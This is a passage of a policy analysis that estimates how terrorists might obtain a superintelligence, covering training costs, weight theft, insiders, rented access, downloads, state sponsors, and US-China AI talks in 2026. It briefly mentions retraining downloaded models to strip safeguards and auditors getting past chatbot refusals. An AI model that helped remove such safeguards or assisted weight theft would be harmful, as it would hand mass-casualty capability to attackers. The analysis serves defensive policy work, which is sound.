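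### How fast the price could fall

It takes less computing every year to train a model of a given capability, because developers find better methods and better data. Suppose that the first superintelligence costs a billion dollars to train. If the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor *r* every year, and hardware prices stay the same, the cost falls by a factor *F* in

ln *F* / ln *r* years.

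| Yearly efficiency gain (*r*) | Years until it costs $100 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The middle column matters because a group as rich as Aum could have raised $100 million. Few other groups could raise that much, but many could raise $1 million.

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024) and covers only *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions two similar estimates: a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues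 inferred from the prices of using open-weight models.

The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into one capability score and separates the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing. Better methods raised the leading models' scores by another 0.297 a year. To get that improvement from computing alone, a developer would have to multiply computing by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

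The weak point is the figure of 0.168, which rests on only twelve models. The central estimate of the rate is 4 or 5 with the two older Llama families and 20 with the newest. Allowing for statistical error, the rate could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The sixtyfold rate comes from a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, about how quickly developers reach a level of ability that others have already reached. For each of several scores on an index of AI ability, the author drew a line through the models that had set records for reaching that score with the least computing. A weighted average of the slopes gave a rate of about 60, and the median gave 16. But the slopes for individual scores ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000. One critic took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and added that developers may have tuned recent models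 to do well on tests. The post's author expects a lower rate of about 20, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If training costs fell at the same rate, a drop from a billion dollars to a million would take ten years at the slow end of that range and less than two at the fast end.

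Terrorists would be catching up rather than leading, but the higher rates are probably still too high for them, because some of that speed comes from *distillation*, training a new model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the computing. Only someone who can use the stronger model can do this. Terrorists who could already use a superintelligence freely would have little reason to train another, so those who tried would probably lack that access and have to use slower methods.

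A small builder may also gain less from better methods than a large one. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training came from innovations whose savings grow with the amount of computing a developer uses. In one comparison, the design behind today's language models was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If superintelligence follows this pattern, its price would fall faster at first than later. There might also be a minimum size of training run below which no method can produce a superintelligence, since these measurements don't guarantee a thousandfold saving.

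Cheaper hardware, by contrast, would shorten the wait. The computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the threefold rate, that would cut the wait for a million-dollar superintelligence from 6.3 years to 5.1.

### Running it

Terrorists who train a superintelligence, or get its weights some other way, still need computers to run it. This is a serious obstacle if their plan requires millions of copies working at once.

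Terrorists would need far less computing power if a few copies of a superintelligence were enough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about the near future, has a leading company using 6% of its computers to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. On the same assumptions, a thousand copies would need 0.006% of the computers. If all the company's computers were worth $100 billion, those would be worth $6 million. The scenario's figures are forecasts, and a very large model might need a roomful of expensive machines to run even one copy.

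Running a model of a given ability also takes less computing over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, not counting hardware improvements. That estimate comes from a few open-weight models over a short period. Pooling it with three estimates based on training lowers the rate to about 2.5-fold a year.

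The need for computers is therefore more likely to limit how much terrorists could do with a superintelligence than to stop them from having one. They could also rent or hijack computers, though other people might notice.

### Downloading

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, so this route depends on whether and when somebody publishes a superintelligence. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. In a May 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, their average lag since January was four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

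The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and outsiders can't compare unreleased ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers can't train for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may not be real, because private testers often rent open-weight models from other companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals.

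If open-weight developers kept up, anyone could download a superintelligence within a year of the first one's creation, even with a lag of eight months instead of four. At most of the rates in the table, the cost of training one would not fall to a million dollars until several years later.

But the lag depends on companies' willingness to publish as well as their skill. A company with the only superintelligence would have strong commercial reasons to keep it to itself, and its government would probably insist that it did. A company in fifth place, however, can win customers from the leaders by giving away a model nearly as good as theirs. By the time it has a superintelligence of its own, the leaders may have a much stronger one, which would make publication seem less alarming.

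A developer could also publish a superintelligence without realising it. Companies test a model before release, but other people often make it more capable afterwards with further training or better supporting software. A model that falls slightly short of the best humans at release might surpass them after others have spent a year improving it.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. *AI and Cheap Weapons* stresses that once a model's weights are on the internet, no government can stop them from spreading. Only the developer, or a government that can give the developer orders, can reliably block this route, and they must do so before the weights are published.

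People may also be able to run downloaded models on ordinary computers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. It is also unclear whether anyone could make a superintelligence small enough to run on one such card.

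### Stealing

A thief could copy the weights as soon as training ends, before the model is released, and avoid the entire cost of development.

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 kinds of attack and sorted attackers into five categories by the effort they can put into one operation. For each category, they described a security level that would probably stop those attackers.

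| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
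| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues put well-resourced terrorist organisations in the third category, along with well-known criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Most terrorist groups would belong in a lower category. A group could have the million dollars and still lack the ten experts. Aum, for example, had the money for an operation in the fourth category, but its scientists had trained in other fields.

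A laboratory that reached the third level should therefore be safe from nearly every terrorist group acting alone, though not from a state. The fifth level was not yet achievable when RAND published its study, and RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was protecting its most capable model under a standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, though not sophisticated insiders. This sounds roughly like RAND's third level without the protection against insiders, but companies publish too few details for outsiders to check. Such secrecy can be a sensible precaution or can hide a weakness, and the public can't tell which.

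No leading company appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights, but weights have leaked after developers shared them with people they trusted. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, but reportedly not into the systems where the company kept its models.

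RAND's categories assume that skill comes from people, which is becoming less true. Casper expected that by around Christmas an open-weight model would be able to hack as well as the best closed models of mid-2026. With such a model, a group with no good hackers might carry out an operation that would once have needed ten of them. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents from four American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, which suggests that ordinary defences work poorly against them.

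AI laboratories should be harder targets than most of those organisations. Unlike the others, they can search for weaknesses in their security using their own models, which are usually months ahead of anything an attacker can download. A company with a superintelligence would have an even bigger advantage if it trusted the system to guard itself. The dangerous period may come slightly before then, when attackers have excellent hacking tools and laboratories haven't yet fixed the weaknesses those tools can find.

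### Help from inside

The radicalised computer scientist in Kallenborn and Ackerman's article would build a superintelligence himself. An employee might also copy a finished model's weights for somebody else, or weaken its safeguards without taking anything.

Building one in secret would be difficult, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips that colleagues want to use. It would be easier if a superintelligence needed little computing. About nine tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. One per cent of the total would have been worth $50 million, and an unauthorised project of that size might be mistaken for an ordinary experiment.

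An employee wouldn't need to know how to make a superintelligence to copy the finished weights. The risk depends on how many people can reach the weights and on whether one person can copy them alone. If 200 employees had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being willing to help terrorists (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one was willing would be about 2% in a year and 18% over ten years. If copying the weights took two people, the chance that at least two were willing would fall to about 0.02% a year.

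Two-person rules are much less effective if willingness to steal the superintelligence spreads from one employee to another. Friends at the same company may adopt the same extreme beliefs, and a recruiter who wins over one of them can ask for an introduction to the next. An insider could also trick a loyal colleague into approving the copy.

Companies have taken some precautions. Anthropic's standard of May 2025 required a second person's approval for some kinds of access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights of a large model fill enormous files, so a speed limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects and had introduced fingerprint checks.

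Employees sometimes steal from AI companies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the computers it uses for AI. They said he had uploaded files for about a year and had connections with two Chinese companies. The files contained designs rather than weights, and his alleged motive was business. Still, the case suggests that a trusted employee can steal files for a long time without being noticed, even at a company with good security.

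Kallenborn and Ackerman think that technical controls probably make it very unlikely that one insider could launch a nuclear weapon, and that the United States has become much better at detecting insiders and keeping them away from weapons. But they call these systems "far from perfect", and other nuclear states may have weaker ones. AI companies face a harder problem in one respect, because an insider can steal a model by copying it. The original stays in place, so the company may not notice the theft as it would notice a missing warhead.

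It is hard to say how likely an insider is to be omnicidal. Few people are, and companies select their employees from a small pool. But an insider doesn't need to share a terrorist group's aims to help it. He might act for money, under threat, or in the belief that he is helping someone else. Background checks can find some of these weaknesses, but unless the company repeats them, they are of little use against someone who becomes radicalised after years in the job.

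### Renting access

Most people use an advanced AI by sending requests to the developer's computers, without ever having a copy of its weights. This is by far the easiest route for terrorists because it requires only an account, and members of Boko Haram and the Houthis have reportedly used commercial AI already.

It also leaves the developer in control, able to refuse a request, keep records and close the account. Casper says that the best known methods for training a model to refuse disguised requests usually take more than a million hours of chip time to find and correct weaknesses. The government auditors got past the safeguards of four chatbots, which shows that companies don't always reach that standard, at least for ordinary attack planning.

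Identity checks add another obstacle. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models. This should exclude people already known to the authorities, but a sympathiser with a clean record could pass. A developer that feared what its superintelligence could do might sell access only to organisations it had inspected, or not sell access at all.

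A group could still try to hide what it wanted the system for. That may become harder as models improve, because a superintelligence should be better than any current model at recognising the purpose behind a series of innocent-looking requests. This ability would help prevent misuse only if the system had also learned to refuse when it recognised a harmful purpose.

Renting access to a model can also lead to possessing one, because a customer can train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy leading American models in this way. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation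 "groundless".

If the accusation is correct, large-scale copying happened despite the companies' efforts to keep such customers out. But the firms named have good models, many skilled engineers and plenty of chips. A terrorist group would have to start with somebody else's open-weight model and do the training itself. A copy learns mainly from the answers it sees, so it would probably be weaker than the original on anything the group hadn't asked about.

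Terrorists may gain more from other people's copying of closed models than from any they could do themselves. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all publish open-weight models. If these companies train them on the outputs of closed American models, anyone can download part of what the American companies were trying to protect. Distillation would then be one reason why open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and better account checks at American companies might lengthen that lag.

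### Supply by a state

A state might give terrorists a superintelligence they couldn't get for themselves. States have often armed groups they favoured. In the 1980s, Libya shipped weapons and explosives to the Irish Republican Army, and the United States gave Afghan fighters anti-aircraft missiles that it later spent years trying to buy back. Iran has supplied Hezbollah and the Houthis with rockets and missiles.

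There is no confirmed case of a state giving a terrorist group a nuclear weapon. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a state that did so couldn't expect to remain anonymous. Over the decade they studied, investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They think investigators who had identified the group could then easily identify the sponsor, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. A leader who understood this would expect the same retaliation as for a direct attack.

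The argument that states won't arm terrorists for fear of being caught applies fairly well to a superintelligence, because only a few states would have one at first and the list of suspects would be short. A sponsor would also have other reasons to refuse. Sponsors rely on a group needing their money, weapons and shelter, and a group with a superintelligence might need none of these. The group could turn the system against the sponsor, or lose control of it. No government benefits from human extinction, so a sponsor would contribute to it only by misjudging the group's aims or the system's behaviour.

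Deterrence would be weaker in other ways. A superintelligence might be good at concealing where it came from, and a copy of a model doesn't reveal its origin the way nuclear material can. Investigators might also not have enough time to trace it after such an attack. A government facing defeat might accept risks it would normally refuse, and part of an intelligence service might act without its leaders' permission.

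A sponsor could reduce its own risk by keeping the weights and giving the group only remote access. The sponsor could then monitor the group's use and cut it off. Many sponsors already provide training and intelligence in a similar way, and this arrangement seems more likely than handing over a superintelligence outright. Remote access might still lead to a catastrophe if the group deceived the sponsor or the system took an order literally.

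The states most often accused of sponsoring terrorism don't build the leading models today, so they would have to steal, buy or develop a superintelligence, or get one from an ally, before they could supply it to terrorists. This route is therefore likely to open later than theft from a leading company, unless a country that builds the leading models starts sponsoring terrorism. Other governments could threaten to retaliate, but they would have little chance of stopping a transfer if it only required copying a file.

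### How the routes compare

The rankings below are rough judgements. They take into account what the group itself would have to provide, including computers to run the model if the group has the weights. A route ranked early may never become available if the people who could block it succeed. Inside help and theft are tied for first because both become possible as soon as a superintelligence exists, before anyone outside the company can use it.

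| Route | Resources needed (1 = fewest) | Order of opening (1 = earliest) | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access | 1 | 3 | A developer sells access and fails to screen out the group |
| Downloading | 2 | 4 | Somebody publishes the weights |
| Inside help | 3 | 1 | An employee with access agrees to help, or is deceived |
| Supply by a state | 4 | 5 | A sponsor has a superintelligence and takes the risk |
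| Stealing | 5 | 1 | The group gets past the developer's security |
| Building | 6 | 6 | The method becomes known and training becomes cheap |

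## How the route changes the size of the risk

Terrorists could get the same superintelligence by stealing it from a laboratory or by downloading it once it is published, but the route largely determines how many people have it, when they get it and what everyone else has by then. Theft would probably give it to very few people, at a time when almost nobody else had one. If the model were published, thousands of people would get it, but companies and governments would already have been using theirs for a while.

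### Few holders or many

Let p be the chance that one holder tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year and succeeds. The holder gets through that year without causing one with probability 1 − p. If there are N holders over T years, the world has to get through NT of these holder-years. (N and T are ordinary numbers here and have nothing to do with the conditions labelled N and T in the chain at the start.) If p never changes and the holders act independently, the world gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

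1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Two invented cases show what this means over 50 years.

| Holders | Yearly chance per holder | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | about 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | about 39% |

Each of the 10,000 holders is on average a hundredth as dangerous as each of the five, but there are 2,000 times as many of them, so the yearly risk is twenty times as high. Nearly all of the 10,000 could be harmless. The risk in the second row would result if just ten of them wanted to kill everyone and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of succeeding.

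*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), by the physician John Sotos, uses a model of this type to estimate how long a civilisation would last once thousands or millions of individuals could destroy it with biotechnology. Sotos wanted to know whether this might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in space. In a model like his, the average wait for a catastrophe is roughly one divided by the product of the number of holders and each holder's yearly chance of causing one, which gives 2,000 years for the five holders and 100 years for the 10,000. His estimates of how long human civilisation would survive ranged from decades to centuries, even when he was optimistic about human psychology.

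The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people who download the same model share its strengths and faults. For example, there might be a 10% chance that its refusals are easy to remove, which would make p 0.00001 for all 10,000 holders, and a 90% chance that nobody can remove them, which would make p zero. The average p would still be 0.000001, but the chance of catastrophe over 50 years would be about 10%, not 39%. If the average stays the same, shared uncertainty lowers the chance of catastrophe because it concentrates the bad outcomes in the same scenarios.

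Holders also react to each other. If whoever attacks first is likely to win, as Herd fears, every new holder gives the others another reason to attack, and p rises with N. If holders watch and restrain each other, p falls as N rises. If it fell in exact proportion, the number of holders wouldn't change the overall risk.

A constant p is even harder to believe, because it assumes the world never gets better at preventing attacks. It also makes catastrophe certain eventually, however small p is. If p started at 0.000001 for each of the 10,000 holders and halved every five years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7% over 50 years and would hardly increase after that. Defences would have to keep improving for p to keep falling, and a new method of attack could undo years of progress.

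The formula isn't much use as a forecast, but it helps to compare routes. A route that leads to 2,000 times as many holders is safer only if the average holder is less than a two-thousandth as dangerous. The risk also depends on whether the route is available. The 39% assumes that 10,000 people already hold a superintelligence, so if there is only a one in ten chance of that, the figure falls to 3.9%.

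### First or late

A thief who copied the first superintelligence would have a great advantage over almost everyone. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that whoever controlled such a system would dominate everyone who lacked one. Armies, police forces and hospitals would still depend on people and ordinary AI, and might not know that a superintelligence existed.

But the developer would still have the original, and far more computers to run it on. From the first day, it might be able to run a million copies, for example, while the group could run only a thousand. Whether this helped would depend on what the developer did with its copies. It might still be testing the system in isolation, or not trust it enough to use it for defense. It might also take months to discover the theft.

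The world will be much better prepared for someone who downloads a superintelligence later. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). When training becomes more efficient, more people can reach a given level of ability, but the largest developers can use the same improvements to go further. Those developers are likely to discover dangerous abilities first, which gives them time to warn governments and build defences before the abilities spread.

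Open-weight models currently lag the best closed ones by months, but some defences take much longer to put in place. A company can fix a flaw in its own software within days, while replacing the old control systems in a country's power stations takes years. So does building shelters, or factories to make protective equipment. A superintelligence could speed up the design work but would still have to wait for concrete, machinery and permits. With a lag of six months, terrorists who downloaded a superintelligence would probably find that computers were well defended but physical infrastructure had hardly changed.

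The same six months could also be a long time in AI development. If superintelligences were improving themselves quickly, a downloaded one might be far inferior to the best ones by the time anybody published it. If progress had slowed, it might be almost as good. Terrorists who acquire a superintelligence late are therefore most dangerous when AI improves slowly and physical defences take a long time to build.

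### Whether defenders with better systems would win

People usually hope that stronger systems in more responsible hands will keep weaker ones in check. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes roughly this view of current AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers.

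This hope fails if attack takes far fewer resources than defence. A thousandfold advantage in computing doesn't help against an attack that takes ten thousand times as many resources to stop as to launch. Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons difficult to build, but nobody knew that before scientists had done the research.

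Bostrom uses "default" to describe a world like ours, where the police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make all states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. If a black-ball technology gave everyone the means of mass destruction, the few people who wanted to use it would be enough to cause that destruction. A superintelligence that anyone could download and retrain might be such a technology, or it might discover others.

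Bostrom's hypothesis is about the devastation of civilisation, which he defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade. That is far short of extinction. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that defenders have missed to kill 15% of humanity, but he has to overcome every defence to kill everyone, while the defenders need to save only a few thousand people. The ease of attack is therefore a strong argument that late holders could kill enormous numbers of people, but a weaker one that they could kill everybody.

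The balance can also change as both sides get better tools. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that greater investment on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. Software shows why. Suppose a developer finds and repairs each flaw in its program with probability q before release, and an attacker with an equally good tool independently finds each flaw with the same probability. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability

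q(1 − q)

because he has to find it and the developer has to have missed it. This is 9% when q is 10%, rises to 25% when q is 50%, and falls to about 1% when q is 99%. Mediocre tools in everyone's hands are worse for the defender than either very bad or very good ones.

A superintelligence might bring q close to 100%, which would make new software very safe. But the calculation assumes that repairs reach everybody who needs them. *AI and Cheap Weapons* expects attackers to keep the advantage against old systems that people depend on and rarely update. Human bodies are even harder to update, since nobody can distribute a repair to eight billion people overnight. The hope that defenders will be stronger therefore seems well founded for maintained computers, but much less so for everything else.

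### Keeping it from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known plan for keeping advanced AI from terrorists. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one state dominance. Terrorists have no large data centres to sabotage, so the plan deals with them separately, through nonproliferation.

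The strategy for keeping dangerous AI abilities from terrorists has three parts. The first is to track advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building in features that reveal a chip's location. The second is to protect model weights from theft. The third is to have AI companies detect and block malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states, even rivals, have an interest in this strategy.

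Their list of "wicked problems", which have no clear technical solution, includes countering insiders, checking that customers are who they claim to be, and verifying that old chips have really gone out of use. This matters because insiders and renters have two of the routes that need the fewest resources.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI chips controlled the way uranium is controlled to limit nuclear weapons, but this comparison is the weakest part of their plan. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. A control that stops a group from gathering 40,000 chips may be useless once 40 are enough. Chip controls could still work well for the first few years, when a superintelligence would be most expensive and the world least prepared.

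Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, objects to trying to stop the spread of AI abilities in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that a new ability usually starts out expensive, so few developers have it, and later becomes cheap. She calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and thinks society should use it to prepare. Stopping the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive control, because ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, similarly argues that controlling developers becomes less practical as their number grows. It proposes ways to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage afterwards.

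The formula supports Toner's point that delay is valuable mainly for what people do with it. If 10,000 people get a superintelligence two years later than they otherwise would, the chance of catastrophe over the 50-year period falls only from 39% to 38%. If defenders use those two years to halve p, the chance falls to 21%.

But if terrorists stole the first superintelligence, defenders would have no time to prepare, so Toner's approach needs good security at the laboratories for at least as long as the preparations take. Her argument is also about AI misuse in general, where defenders usually have some idea of what to prepare for, whereas a superintelligence might find methods of attack that nobody had thought of. Defenders with their own superintelligence could look for those methods first, though they might find some they couldn't block.

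### The dispute over open models

Defenders of open models have a different objection to nonproliferation. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to continue. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limiting AI to a few providers would also make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same systems. They prefer to make society resilient.

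Their fear of surveillance has some basis. Bostrom describes one possible response to a vulnerable world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials intervene when somebody seems to be preparing a catastrophe. He warns that such a system would carry grave dangers of its own and doesn't propose building it now. But if superintelligence could ever be trained on a few ordinary computers, it is hard to see how anyone could prevent all terrorists from training one without monitoring on roughly that scale.

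Concentration could also increase the risk of extinction. Five holders are as dangerous as 10,000 downloaders if each of the five has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, instead of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks unaccountable governments or companies are that dangerous has a coherent reason to prefer openness. The comparison leaves out tyranny, which might be terrible even if everyone survived.

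Two things count against extending this argument to a superintelligence. A government that allowed publication couldn't withdraw the model if the decision proved wrong. And Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on their view that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control, as earlier technologies did. They may be right, but then there will be no superintelligence of the kind Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine for anyone to download. One can support publishing today's models, for the reasons Howard gives, and still oppose publishing a system that could plan human extinction for anyone who asked.

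### Which measures block which routes

Much of the policy dispute is easier to follow if one asks which route a measure would affect.

| Measure | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from hackers | Stealing | Building, and downloading a published model |
| Vetting staff and requiring two people for access | Inside help | Building, downloading, and theft by outsiders |
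| Checking customers and monitoring their use | Renting access | Anyone who has the weights |
| Keeping weights unpublished | Downloading | Every other route |
| Controlling chips | Building, while it takes many chips | An insider who copies the weights |
| Threatening retaliation | Supply by a state | Groups without a sponsor |
| Preparing society | Every route, given enough time | Theft of the first superintelligence |

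Security and vetting can't stop a group that trains its own superintelligence cheaply. Chip controls can't prevent an employee from copying an existing one, but they might limit how many copies his accomplices could run.

Securing one route may achieve little while another stays open. If each year there were a 1% chance that terrorists steal a superintelligence, a 1% chance that an insider gives them one and a 10% chance that they download one, the chance of at least one of these happening would be 11.8%. Perfect security against outside hackers would reduce it only to 10.9%. Even that reduction is optimistic, because a group that can't steal the system will look for another way to get it.

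The best use of money would also change once someone published a superintelligence. Before then, security and vetting at the few companies that had one would matter most. Afterwards, a government could still slow terrorists down by limiting their access to computers, but most of its effort would have to go into defences that work against people who already have the system.

### What the United States and China have agreed

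No single government can block the download route. If the United States forbade its companies to publish a superintelligence, a Chinese company could still publish one a few months later. Several leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries would address much of the problem.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said their governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Anthropic's model Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. On 19 May, China's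 foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Before the next round of talks in September, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that he expected to discuss both open- and closed-weight models, which would bear directly on the downloading route. The talks left out export controls on chips, so they did not address the first part of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first of its kind under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

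The summit that followed produced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", a phrase broad enough to include terrorism. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and compares them with the voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to avoid accidental war.

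If somebody stole a superintelligence, the government that learned of the theft could use a channel of this kind to warn the other within hours, and both could start protecting their most important systems. It could also assure the other that it wasn't behind an attack by the thieves, which might prevent a war. The Cold War hotline shows that such channels can take on new tasks. War on the Rocks describes how the 1963 link led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose work the two countries extended to computer incidents in 2013. But a warning only helps if the government knows about the theft and is willing to admit it.

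After the September summit, Bessent said that future talks could cover both the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors and AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such tests could help a developer recognise that a model was too dangerous to publish, but they would reduce the risk only if the developer then withheld it.

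Six days later the United States, acting alone, tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent presented these limits as part of the competition with China. Rules on renting computing power could also make it harder for terrorists to run a stolen superintelligence, if rental companies had to check every customer and not only Chinese ones.

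When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, the main result on AI concerned their own armed forces. According to VOA, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi also called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

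The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. By late November, neither government appeared to have published the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had promised in May, or any result from the session.
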